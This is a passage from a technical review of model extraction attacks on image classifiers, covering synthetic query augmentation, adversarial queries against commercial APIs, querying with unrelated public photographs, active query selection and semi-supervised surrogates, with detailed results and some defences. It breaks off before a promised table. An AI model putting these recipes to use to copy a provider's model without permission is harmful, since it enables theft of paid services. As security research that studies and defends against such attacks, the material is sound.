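Juuti and colleagues wanted surrogates that were also good copies of the target models. They attacked two classifiers, one for MNIST digits (98% accurate) and one for the 43 classes of German traffic signs in GTSRB (95% accurate).

Their most effective change for small seed sets took no queries at all. Papernot and colleagues had trained each surrogate briefly at a fixed learning rate. Juuti and colleagues chose the learning rate and training time by cross-validation: they split the labelled seeds into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this for many settings. With 100 digits and no synthetic variants, fidelity rose from 40.0% to 82.9%. (Their fidelity score is an average that gives every class equal weight.)

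They also changed the direction of the steps. In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, they showed that the original attack can make successive copies cover the same region, because each one moves towards the nearest other class. Their alternative, T-RND, steps towards a randomly chosen other class. It also quadruples the set in each round, so five rounds turn 100 digits into 102,400. In the best version, each step consists of several smaller ones, and the attacker recomputes the slopes in between. A cruder method, COLOR, does not use the surrogate and randomly shifts the brightness of each colour channel across the whole picture.

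The table compares fidelity, starting from ten real pictures per class.

| Attack | Digits, seeds only | Digits, 102,400 queries | Signs, seeds only | Signs, 110,880 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Jacobian attack | 40.0% | 95.1% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Tuned training, T-RND | 82.9% | 97.9% | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| Tuned training, COLOR | – | – | 32.0% | 62.5% |

The original attack's 16.9% on traffic signs is far below the 71.42% accuracy that Papernot and colleagues reported. Juuti and colleagues used fewer than half as many seeds, but the data split probably matters more. GTSRB contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, taken as a car approaches it. Juuti and colleagues kept all photographs of a sign on one side of the split and note that the earlier study did not. The earlier study may therefore have tested its surrogates on signs that were already among their seeds.

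COLOR produced the best copy of the traffic-sign classifier, although it doesn't use the surrogate's gradients. Photographs of signs vary widely in lighting, so changing an image's brightness produces something close to another real photograph. On digits, COLOR lowered fidelity by seven points. Its surrogate was also poor for crafting adversarial examples. Those meant to make the victim name a particular wrong sign succeeded 27.5% of the time, compared with 84.8% for T-RND's surrogate. Using the surrogate's gradients seems to matter more for fooling a victim than for copying it.

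Juuti and colleagues provide the plainest comparison of real and synthetic data, in a test that used no variants and changed only the number of seeds. Going from 5 to 50 real pictures per class raised fidelity by 23 points on digits, to 93%, and by 29 points on signs, to 47% with 2,150 photographs. Starting from 430 sign photographs, the best slope-based variants reached 50.8% after about 110,000 queries, so adding 1,720 photographs was nearly as effective as adding about 110,000 variants.

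Synthetic variants worked better on the digits. 500 real pictures gave 93%, while 100 real pictures and their variants gave 97.9% but required 200 times as many queries. Juuti and colleagues conclude that synthetic samples help but are "less efficient than using natural samples". An attacker who can find another thousand real pictures should therefore use them before generating variants.

A provider can also notice synthetic variants because their distances from earlier queries are unusually regular, while the distances between ordinary customers' pictures roughly follow a bell curve.

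### Where the method breaks

Each step changes a pixel by at most $\lambda$, so a variant made in $j$ steps differs from its seed by at most $j\lambda$ at any pixel. After six doublings, each seed has become 64 images, counting the seed itself. Of these, $\binom{6}{j}$ are exactly $j$ steps from the seed, which gives 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1 images for $j = 0$ to $6$, with an average of three steps.

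All the variants of a seed are therefore the same picture with different perturbations added. Querying them can show where the victim's answer changes near that picture, but no sequence of such steps will turn the front of a red car into the side of a truck. If the seeds leave out a class, the surrogate learns about it only when the victim happens to assign that class to a variant, and even then it learns to attach the missing name to a distorted picture of something else.

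In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018), Jacobian steps produced images that the victim misclassified, and querying with natural samples gave the most accurate copies. The wrong labels are still useful to someone who wants to reproduce the victim's behavior on distorted inputs, but they are training errors for someone who wants a working classifier.

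A hundred seeds cover handwritten digits fairly well, since there are only so many ways to write a 7. They cover photographs badly. The version of the attack in *MAZE* used 100 seeds, six rounds and soft labels:

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.04% | 62.65% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 92.26% | 25.11% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.25% | 17.16% |
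| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.43% | 12.80% |

On the traffic signs, 100 seeds are little more than two per class. Accuracy stagnated after the sixth round. Juuti and colleagues also found that the rate at which surrogate and victim agreed on random inputs plateaued at the sixth round.

The attack also performs poorly with more queries. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) used 50,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 victim with 94.36% accuracy, and their surrogates had the victim's own architecture. The original attack reached 34.57% with hard labels and 41.00% with soft ones. Random target classes, which had helped on traffic signs, made almost no difference with hard labels (34.35%) and added about two points with soft ones (43.33%). The from-scratch surrogate that Oliynyk and colleagues trained on hard labels for only 1,000 real images reached 50.41%. The victims and networks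 differ, but fifty times as many queries should have offset much of that difference.

### Adversarial examples made from fresh photographs

*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) avoids the coverage problem by drawing a new batch of real images in every round. The attacker alters each image so that the surrogate misclassifies it, sends the altered version to the victim, and uses the answers to retrain the last layers of a public pre-trained network. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) groups this attack with the Jacobian attack and T-RND as attacks that start from a limited number of in-domain samples. The grouping is fair with respect to how the images are altered, but the CloudLeak attacker needs about as many photographs as queries, a much stronger assumption than a hundred seeds.

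Yu and colleagues' own method of alteration, FeatureFool, works on the network's internal description of an image. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the activations of a hidden layer for image $x$, and let $x_t$ be a guide image from another class. FeatureFool looks for the altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x', x) + \mu \cdot \max\big(D(\varphi(x'), \varphi(x_t)) - D(\varphi(x'), \varphi(x)) + M,\; 0\big)$$

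where $d$ measures the change to the picture and $D$ the distance between two sets of activations. The first term keeps the alteration small. The second is zero only once the altered image is closer to the guide than to its original by at least the margin $M$, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The aim is to produce images close to the victim's decision boundary, where each answer should be most informative. Yu and colleagues justify this with a simplified case. If the boundary is a flat surface in $p$-dimensional space, about $p$ points on it are enough to fix its position, while far more would be needed if they were placed randomly. The weakness of this argument is that the attacker can only find points near the surrogate's boundary, which may be some distance from the victim's, particularly in the early rounds.

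They tested the attack on commercial services. The table gives results at the largest budget in their main comparison, with 2020 prices.

| Service and task | Victim | Queries | Price | Unaltered photographs | FeatureFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 77.93% | 2,150 | $2.15 | 70.03% | 76.05% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 90.69% | 2,550 | $7.65 | 79.22% | 88.14% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 92.10% | 1,500 | $1.80 | 76.10% | 91.60% |
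| Face++, facial emotions | 72.10% | 2,000 | $1.00 | 58.10% | 70.76% |

The surrogates cost less than eight dollars each and came within three points of their victims' accuracy. Most of that accuracy came from real photographs and pre-trained networks, since surrogates trained on unaltered photographs alone reached between 58% and 79%. Altering the photographs added 6 to 15.5 points. Some figures vary within the paper; for example, a later comparison lists the traffic-sign surrogate at 74.25%.

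Yu and colleagues write that this advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows, but their results are mixed. The advantage fell for traffic signs, from 21.6 points at 1,290 queries to 6.0 at 2,150, while for flowers and offensive images it grew with every increase in the query budget. The budgets were too small to show where the benefit would end.

The Jacobian attack, run against the same services, reached 81.76% on flowers with 2,550 queries, and FeatureFool needed about 2,000 to match it. The surrogates in this comparison were pre-trained, so the Jacobian attack's poor results on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to surrogates that had to learn visual features from scratch, starting with a hundred images.

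Later attacks also probed near the boundary. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists two: BEST (2022), which selects the examples the model is most uncertain about, and SPSG (2024), which groups neighbouring pixels to estimate gradients from fewer queries. Adversarial alterations don't help with every kind of starting image. When Oliynyk and colleagues applied them to generated images, accuracy changed by less than four points in either direction.

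## Unrelated public datasets

An attacker with no images from the victim model's domain can still download millions of unrelated ones. For example, the attacker can send ordinary photographs to a traffic sign classifier, which labels each one as a type of sign, and train the surrogate on those labels. Almost none of the labels describe the photographs correctly, but surrogates trained this way can recognise real signs. *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) introduced this attack for deep networks.

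### What a wrong answer teaches

A classifier divides its probability among its own classes whatever the picture shows. Suppose an attacker sends a photograph of a sofa to a victim model that sorts pictures into cats, trucks and ships, and the model outputs 0.55 for cat, 0.35 for truck and 0.10 for ship. None of these classes is right, but the probabilities depend on how the victim weighs the picture's features. Perhaps the soft fabric counts towards cat and the straight edges towards truck. A surrogate that learns to reproduce such probabilities for many thousands of objects has to weigh features roughly as the victim does, and that weighting also works on real cats and trucks.

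A hard label would label the sofa only as "cat". With the cross-entropy loss, each training step changes the surrogate's score for class $k$ in proportion to $p_k - \hat{p}_k$, the victim's probability minus the surrogate's. If the surrogate currently gives the sofa probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the two kinds of label change its scores as follows.

| | Cat | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
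| Victim's soft label | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Surrogate's current prediction | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Push from the soft label | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Push from the hard label | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The soft label raises the surrogate's probability for truck and slightly lowers its probability for cat, which brings it closer to the victim. The hard label lowers truck and raises cat. Enough queries can make up for this, because the victim will label some other sofa-like pictures "truck" and the errors partly cancel. Hard labels lose less information on in-domain pictures. If the victim gives a real cat 0.99, the hard label is almost the same as the soft one. Hard labels should therefore hurt an attacker with unrelated pictures more than one with in-domain pictures.

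The query images also have to make the victim predict every class, which random noise fails to do. In *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that a digit classifier labeled most noise images "6" and a CIFAR-10 classifier labeled most of them "frog". A surrogate trained on 100,000 noise images agreed with the CIFAR-10 victim on 10.6% of test images, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. A surrogate trained on 100,000 ImageNet photographs agreed on 81.57%.

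Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021), in a follow-up also titled *Copycat CNN*, tried to show directly that unrelated photographs cover the victim's classes. They took the 4,096 numbers that a digit classifier computes just before its final scores, and projected them onto a plane for both real digits and unrelated photographs. Photographs that the victim had labelled "7" landed next to real 7s, and the results were similar for a classifier of facial expressions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because for each real image they plotted only the three nearest photographs with the same label, out of 200,000. They also rescaled the two groups separately, which removes any overall distance between them. The accuracy of the resulting surrogates is better evidence that the photographs cover the classes.

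### Random photographs against in-domain ones

In 2018, Correia-Silva and colleagues queried three victims that returned hard labels, using 3,420,662 photographs, nearly all from ImageNet and the rest from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. For comparison, they also attacked each victim with in-domain images. All victims and surrogates were VGG-16 networks, a standard deep design, initialized with public pre-trained weights. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes.

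| Victim's task | Victim | In-domain queries | Unrelated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.4% | 83.0% |
| Nine kinds of object | 95.3% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Crosswalks in satellite images | 95.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Unrelated photographs clearly outperformed in-domain images only on the object-classification task. The victim model for that task was trained on CIFAR-10 without the frog class, and the in-domain images came from STL-10, which includes the same nine classes. Oliynyk and colleagues object that the attack with unrelated photographs used many more queries. It used almost 13 times as many as the in-domain attack, which used 269,100.

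The difference in the number of distinct photographs was even larger. STL-10 has 11,700 labelled pictures in the nine shared classes, and 269,100 is exactly 23 times that number, so the in-domain attacker almost certainly had 11,700 photographs and 22 altered copies of each. The attacker using unrelated pictures had nearly 300 times as many distinct photographs. ImageNet also has many pictures of dogs, ships and trucks, so its pictures did best on the one task to which many of them were related.

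In the 2021 study, the unrelated photographs worked best on all seven tasks. Overlapping classes can't fully explain this, since a surrogate trained with ordinary photographs reached 99.6% of the victim's accuracy at reading handwritten digits. However, the attack again used about three million photographs. The last column of the table gives the smallest tested number of unrelated photographs that brought the surrogate above 90% of the victim's accuracy.

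| Task | In-domain queries | Share of victim's accuracy, in-domain | Share of victim's accuracy, 3 million unrelated | Unrelated queries to pass 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 human actions | 101,104 | 58.3% | 96.7% | 500,000 |
| Handwritten digits | 55,000 | 94.5% | 99.6% | 100,000 |
| Facial expressions | 65,660 | 93.8% | 98.1% | 500,000 |
| Nine kinds of object | 269,100 | 94.4% | 98.4% | 100,000 |
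| Pedestrians | 19,600 | 98.6% | 99.7% | 500,000 |
| House numbers | 26,032 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 500,000 |
| Traffic signs | 30,000 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100,000 |

Correia-Silva and colleagues write that accuracy levels off at about 100,000 queries on most tasks. Their figures in the last column don't fit this claim well, because 100,000 photographs were not enough to pass 90% on four of the seven tasks. For pedestrians, 19,600 in-domain images worked better than 100,000 unrelated ones, as did 26,032 for house numbers and 65,660 for facial expressions.

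In-domain images did badly only on human actions and traffic signs, where the collections themselves were poor. Networks trained on them with the true labels reached 29.7% and 82.9%, far below the victims' 69.2% and 97.9%. So a very large and varied set of unrelated photographs can beat a small or narrow in-domain set, but with equal numbers of images, the in-domain ones were usually better queries.

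The 2018 study also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Emotion API. The unrelated photographs cost $342.07 and gave a surrogate with 34.1% accuracy on the seven expressions. The 65,660 in-domain queries cost $6.57 and gave 35.4%. The service scored only 35.1% on that test, so neither surrogate had much accuracy to gain by copying it.

### Copies made with 60,000 queries

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) used far smaller budgets and assumed that the victim returns soft labels and that the attacker doesn't know what the victim's classes mean. Its four victims recognised 256 kinds of object (Caltech256), 200 species of bird (CUBS200), 67 types of indoor scene (Indoor67) and five grades of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs (Diabetic5). Victims and surrogates were ResNet-34s that started from ImageNet weights.

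The attacker drew queries from either the 1.2 million images in ImageNet or 550,000 images from OpenImages, a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. As a reference, Orekondy and colleagues also trained surrogates on the victims' training images, labelled by the victims. For the unrelated sources, the table shows accuracy after 60,000 queries. "Learned" selection steers the attack towards useful categories of picture.

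| Surrogate's queries | Objects | Birds | Indoor scenes | Eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Victim's accuracy) | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| Victim's own training images | 82.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, random | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| OpenImages, random | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, learned | 76.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 44.6% |
| OpenImages, learned | 74.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 47.7% |

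Surrogates trained on random ImageNet queries reached between 82% and 96% of the victims' accuracy. They also reached 91% of the accuracy of surrogates trained on the victims' own images for objects, 97% for birds, 89% for indoor scenes and 88% for eye disease.

These figures overstate how well the unrelated images worked. The bird classifier had about 6,000 training images, and the attacker needed ten times that many ImageNet queries to come within three points of the own-data surrogate. For eye disease, the ratio of queries to training images was less than two, but accuracy was low. Guessing scores 20% because the test set has 200 images for each of the five grades. The victim scored 38.1 points above guessing and the surrogate 27.7, or 73% of the victim's advantage.

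The surrogate identified 68% of the test birds, although more than 90% of the bird species never appeared among the queries. ImageNet and OpenImages gave similar results, and Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large, diverse set of images will work.

The diversity of a query set matters more than its size. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack using retinal photographs to query victim models trained for other tasks. The surrogates' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%, although the dataset has more than 85,000 training images. Retinal photographs look much alike, so a classifier's responses to them reveal very little about how it tells birds or trucks apart.

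*Knockoff Nets* is also known for copying a commercial service for about $30, but that attack used pictures related to the service's task. The service described the faces in a photograph and returned nothing if there were none, so Orekondy and colleagues queried it with faces, taken either from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, or from cropped OpenImages pictures. The surrogates reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy on test sets that the researchers built by checking the service's own answers. Such services charged $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so $30 bought 15,000 to 30,000 queries.

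### When the service returns only a class

Atli and colleagues tested whether Knockoff Nets was a realistic threat. They sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of its 1,000 categories, to models trained for three of the original tasks and two new ones. With soft labels, they largely confirmed the original results, except on eye disease. In a second experiment, they compared attackers who received soft labels with those who received hard labels.

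| Victim's task | Victim | Main experiment, soft | Second experiment, soft | Second experiment, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech256) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds (CUBS200) | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Eye disease (Diabetic5) | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

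On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 71.1% with soft labels to 53.6% with hard ones in a like-for-like comparison, a drop of 17.5 points. The soft-label attack had reached 88.2% in an earlier experiment, and Atli and colleagues do not explain why it did so much worse the second time.

They suggest that hard labels do more damage when the victim has many classes, because naming one class out of 200 leaves out more information than naming one out of five. The large losses on birds and Caltech256 fit this explanation, but CIFAR-10 lost 17.5 points with only ten classes, while traffic signs lost less than one point with 43.

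A hard-label attack can probably score higher than the 53.6%. Pal and colleagues also used 100,000 ImageNet images to get hard labels from a CIFAR-10 victim, and their surrogate's fidelity was 81.57%. Their victim was a smaller network and fidelity is a different measure, but these differences hardly account for the 28-point gap. The nine-class Copycat surrogate reached 94.0% accuracy with hard labels and millions of queries. In *Knockoff Nets*, the Caltech256 surrogates trained on hard labels were 76% to 84% as accurate as those trained on soft labels, compared with 61% for Atli and colleagues. Differences in training seem a more likely cause of the very low scores than hard labels alone.

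Soft labels still help an attacker who queries with unrelated data. In Pal and colleagues' tests with 10,000 queries, soft labels raised fidelity from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on traffic signs. With hard labels, their best attacks needed about 30,000 queries to do as well.

Surrogates keep most of their accuracy when the service returns only part of the soft label. For Caltech256, Orekondy and colleagues found that surrogates trained on the top two probabilities reached 91% of the accuracy of those trained on all 256, and those trained on the top five reached 96%. Rounding every probability to two decimal places reduced accuracy by about 1%.

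Atli and colleagues also tested the attack on two smaller victims trained from scratch, while still using a pre-trained ResNet-34 as the surrogate. The traffic-sign surrogate reached 54.5% accuracy against the victim's 91.5%, and the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 61.4% against the victim's 84.5%. They conclude that the attack works best when the victim also starts from pre-trained weights. Starting from ImageNet weights may lead both models to represent ImageNet photographs similarly, which would leave the surrogate less to learn.

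But a victim trained from scratch can still be stolen. Pal and colleagues trained both victim and surrogate from scratch, with the same architecture, and their traffic-sign surrogate reached 91.42% fidelity after 100,000 hard-label queries. This fits Oliynyk and colleagues' advice to train the surrogate the same way as the victim.

### How unrelated the pictures really are

The main objection to these results is that ImageNet contains many of the victim models' classes. Atli and colleagues note that 42% of the Caltech256 classes are also ImageNet categories, the same figure Orekondy and colleagues had reported. The overlap was 15% for indoor scenes, 1% for birds and zero for eye disease.

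Counting shared class names can understate the overlap. CIFAR-10's classes are broad ("dog", "bird"), while most of ImageNet's are narrow, such as a particular breed. Atli and colleagues first list CIFAR-10 as having no labels in common with ImageNet, but later say that the two share families of classes. The 1% figure for birds has the same problem. A surrogate trained without images of a particular sparrow species can still learn a lot from the victim's outputs for other small brown birds. When Orekondy and colleagues used an attack that selects its own categories against the bird classifier, it selected mostly birds and other animals.

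As a defence, Atli and colleagues trained a filter to separate ImageNet photographs from images in the victim's own domain. It caught 99% of the ImageNet queries sent to the traffic-sign and eye-disease victims, 96% of those sent to the CIFAR-10 victim and 93% of those sent to the bird classifier. For Caltech256, it caught only 63% and wrongly flagged 44% of legitimate images, so attacking that victim with ImageNet is close to an in-domain attack, even if ImageNet is described as unrelated data.

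Overlap also affects which classes the surrogate learns well. The CIFAR-10 victim rarely labeled ImageNet photographs "deer" or "horse", and the surrogate fell furthest behind on those two classes, scoring 84% against the victim's 95% on deer and 79% against 96% on horses. The gap was four points for trucks and ships. Correia-Silva and colleagues dealt with such imbalances in 2021 by duplicating images from the rare classes and discarding some from the common ones, which requires no extra queries. The method needs at least a few answers for every class, and they concede that random photographs cannot guarantee that.

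An attacker does not always need semantically similar public data, although Thesia and Suthar list this need as the main limitation of Knockoff Nets in their 2026 comparison of attacks. Traffic signs share no labels with ImageNet, and the filter separated the two almost perfectly, but the surrogate still reached 97% of the victim's accuracy. The handwritten digits in the 2021 Copycat study are another counterexample.

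The eye-disease results support the objection better. The surrogates reached 82% of the victim's accuracy in the original study and 75% in the replication, the lowest share in both. Orekondy and colleagues observed that this victim made confident predictions on every kind of image, so its soft labels carried little more information than hard ones. The task may matter too, because ordinary photographs contain plenty of the coloured shapes and outlines that distinguish traffic signs, but probably very little that resembles a small lesion on a retina.

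### Choosing queries from a pool

Copycat CNN sent its whole collection to the victim without selecting queries, although *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) credits its success to careful query selection. An attacker with a limited budget can send only part of a collection, and usually picks that part by active learning.

The learned selection in *Knockoff Nets* chooses among categories of picture. It requires a pool whose images already have category labels, though these need not match the victim's classes. The attack picks a category, sends some of its pictures, scores the answers and updates its preference for that category:

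$$H_{t+1}(z) = H_t(z) + \alpha\,(r_t - \bar{r}_t)\,(1 - \pi_t(z))$$

Here $H_t(z)$ is the preference for category $z$ at step $t$, $\pi_t(z)$ is the probability of picking it, $r_t$ is the latest reward, $\bar{r}_t$ is the average of recent rewards and $\alpha$ is the step size. A category whose reward exceeds the recent average becomes more likely to be picked. With unrelated pools, the reward combined the victim's certainty (its highest class probability minus its second highest), the variety of classes in its predictions and the surrogate's current loss.

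Orekondy and colleagues write that learned selection improved accuracy consistently, by up to 4.5 points. The 4.5-point gain was for birds with OpenImages, but the gain for Caltech256 was less than one point, and accuracy for eye disease fell from 47.7% to 44.6% with ImageNet. The method saved many more queries when the pool also contained the victims' own training images. On birds, it then needed 10,000 queries to match 60,000 random ones. Selection seems to help most when the pool contains some clearly better images.

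Pal and colleagues choose individual pictures and need no category labels. Their method is better known as ActiveThief, the name they gave it in 2020. Their pool was 100,000 ImageNet images, and the victims returned hard labels. With a budget of 30,000 queries, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends 6,000 random images and keeps the answers aside to check the surrogate's progress.
2. The attacker sends 3,000 more random images and trains a first surrogate on the answers.
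3. The surrogate predicts probabilities for every image that remains in the pool, which costs no queries.
4. A selection rule uses these predictions to pick 2,100 images, which the attacker sends to the victim.
5. The attacker retrains the surrogate on all the answers so far, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten rounds.

They compared four selection rules with random choice. The uncertainty rule picks the images whose predictions have the highest entropy,

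$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{p}_k \log \hat{p}_k$$

For three classes, a prediction of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 has an entropy of about 1.10, and one of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.11, so the rule would send the picture with the first prediction. But it may choose thousands of pictures that are uncertain in the same way.

The diversity rule, called K-center, avoids such repetition. It picks the image whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of the nearest image already chosen, adds it to the chosen set and repeats. This spreads the queries out, but some of them may do little to improve the surrogate.

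The adversarial rule picks the pictures that would need the smallest change for the surrogate to classify them differently. These lie close to the surrogate's decision boundary. Unlike attacks that expand a seed set, this method queries the victim model with the original pictures and uses the altered copies only to measure distance to the boundary.

The combined rule first uses the adversarial rule to make a shortlist the size of the whole budget, then applies K-center to choose a varied subset. It did best in 13 of the 20 combinations of victim and budget. The table compares its fidelity with that of random choice. The last column gives the smallest tested budget at which the combined rule matched the fidelity of 30,000 random queries.

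| Victim's task | Random, 10,000 | Combined, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | Combined, 30,000 | Queries to match 30,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 62.36% | 73.51% | 71.57% | 83.38% | 10,000 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 91.64% | 95.40% | 97.36% | 98.18% | 15,000 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 67.72% | 70.79% | 83.84% | 86.71% | 20,000 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 63.75% | 61.52% | 76.82% | 78.36% | 30,000 |

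The saving ranged from two thirds of the queries on clothing to almost none on CIFAR-10. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On clothing, the combined rule's fidelity fell from 83.24% at 20,000 queries to 80.83% at 25,000, then rose to 83.38% at 30,000, so a gap of one or two points on CIFAR-10 means little. Selection requires retraining the surrogate in every round, which takes computing time but no queries. Pal and colleagues used the same approach on text classifiers, with sentences from Wikipedia as the pool.

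*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) applies three rules in sequence, again with hard labels. The first keeps the pictures with the highest entropy. The second groups these by how the entropy would change if the pixels changed, and takes pictures from every group for variety. The third picks pictures on which the surrogate and victim are likely to disagree. Since the attacker doesn't yet know the victim's answers for these, the rule selects the new candidates closest to earlier queries that the surrogate still gets badly wrong.

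Karmakar and Basu derive the method from a single objective, the entropy of the surrogate's predictions minus its mismatch with the victim. As written, this objective would favour pictures on which the two models already agree, but the third rule selects pictures on which they disagree. The rule makes sense on its own, since disagreement shows where the surrogate has most to learn, but the derivation gives it little support.

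The hardest test of Marich used 8,429 ImageNet queries and a different type of network to attack a CIFAR-10 victim with 91.82% accuracy. The surrogate reached 56.11%, while the best of five simpler methods, among them random choice, entropy and K-center, reached 40.66%. That 15-point gain is much larger than any Pal and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, but random choice gave them 63.75% fidelity with 10,000 queries. The victims, networks and measures differ, but the comparison suggests that part of Marich's advantage came from weak competitors.

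Marich did well with very few queries against a logistic regression victim that classified handwritten digits with 90.82% accuracy. With 1,863 images of handwritten letters, its surrogate reached 73.98% accuracy, compared with 52.60% for the best rival. With only 959 CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 81.06%, compared with 77.93%. Surprisingly, photographs of animals and vehicles worked better than handwriting. Logistic regression has only one weight per pixel for each class, so varied brightness patterns are probably enough to reveal those weights. The result may not carry over to deep networks.

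*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes two later attacks, both from 2024, that add to these rules. Army of Thieves trains several surrogates and selects pictures on which they disagree. AugSteal, designed for hard labels, filters the pool by the image regions that drive a prediction and mixes pictures to get more from each answer. In all of these methods, most of the pool never goes to the victim. Pal and colleagues sent at most 30,000 of their 100,000 images, and semi-supervised training could still use the rest.

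## Using unlabelled samples that are never sent to the victim

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones, so an attacker can also train the surrogate on the images left over when the query budget runs out. A provider who monitors incoming queries never sees these images.

### Why an image without a label can help

A large collection of unlabelled images shows what the inputs look like, even though the attacker doesn't know which labels the victim would assign to them. Semi-supervised methods use this information to train the surrogate by making two assumptions.

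Small changes to an image, such as mirroring it or shifting it by a few pixels, do not change its class. The attacker can therefore penalise the surrogate when its predictions for two altered copies of an image differ, without knowing which prediction is right.

The other is that images of the same class cluster together, so the boundary between two classes should run through the sparse region between clusters. Picture two clouds of dots on a sheet of paper, with one labelled dot in each. Many lines separate the two labelled dots, but a lot of them cut through a cloud. Anyone who can see the unlabelled dots would draw the line through the gap. The attacker gets the same effect by training the surrogate to make confident predictions on unlabelled images. A classifier is least confident near its boundary, so this training moves the boundary away from the clusters.

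The second assumption fails if the clusters don't match the victim's classes. Scans of tumours, for example, might cluster by hospital or by patient, and a boundary between those clusters would not help separate benign tumours from malignant ones.

### MixMatch, step by step

*MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) built both assumptions into one training procedure. Each step uses equal-sized batches of labelled and unlabelled images.

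**Guess a label.** For each unlabelled image, the procedure makes $M$ copies $\hat{u}_1, \dots, \hat{u}_M$ with random flips and crops, and averages the current model's predictions for them:

$$\bar{q} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat{p}(\hat{u}_m)$$

Berthelot and colleagues used two copies throughout.

**Sharpen the guess.** The procedure then makes the average more confident by raising each probability to a power and rescaling so that they sum to 1 again:

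$$q_k = \frac{\bar{q}_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar{q}_j^{\,1/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets the strength. At $T=1$ nothing changes, and as $T$ approaches 0 the guess turns into a hard label. The standard setting is 0.5, which squares each probability. Suppose the model gives these predictions for two copies of one picture:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
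| Second copy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average squared | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Divided by their sum, 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last row becomes the training target for this picture.

**Mix the images.** The procedure blends each image $x_1$ with a randomly chosen partner $x_2$ from either batch, and blends their labels $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the same proportion:

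$$x' = m\,x_1 + (1-m)\,x_2 \qquad p' = m\,p_1 + (1-m)\,p_2$$

The share $m$ is random but never below 0.5, so the blend stays closer to $x_1$ and keeps $x_1$'s status as labelled or unlabelled. If a labelled dog image makes up 80% of the blend and the picture from the table 20%, the new target is 0.84 for dog, 0.16 for cat and close to 0 for fox. Training on blends makes the model's predictions change gradually from one image to the next.

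**Combine two losses.** Write $\mathcal{X}'$ for the blended labelled images and $\mathcal{U}'$ for the blended unlabelled ones. The total loss is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}'|}\sum_{(x,p)\in\mathcal{X}'}\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log\hat{p}_k(x)\right) + \beta\,\frac{1}{K|\mathcal{U}'|}\sum_{(u,q)\in\mathcal{U}'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(q_k-\hat{p}_k(u)\right)^2$$

The labelled part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy. The unlabelled part uses squared differences because they are bounded, so a badly wrong guess does less damage. The weight $\beta$ rises gradually over the first 16,000 steps, to 75 for CIFAR-10 and 250 for SVHN.

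Berthelot and colleagues also removed the components one at a time, using 250 true labels on CIFAR-10. The error rate was 11.80% with the full procedure, 17.09% with a single copy per image, 27.83% without sharpening, and 39.11% without mixing. Mixing only the unlabelled images with each other was nearly as good as the full procedure (12.35%), while mixing only the labelled ones was much worse (32.16%).

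### Copying a classifier with 250 queries

Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch for extraction. Their victims were two small networks (WideResNet-28-2), one with 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and one with 97.36% on SVHN. The attacker queried the victim with a few hundred or a few thousand images, then trained a surrogate either on those images alone or with MixMatch, which also used the unsent images. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy.

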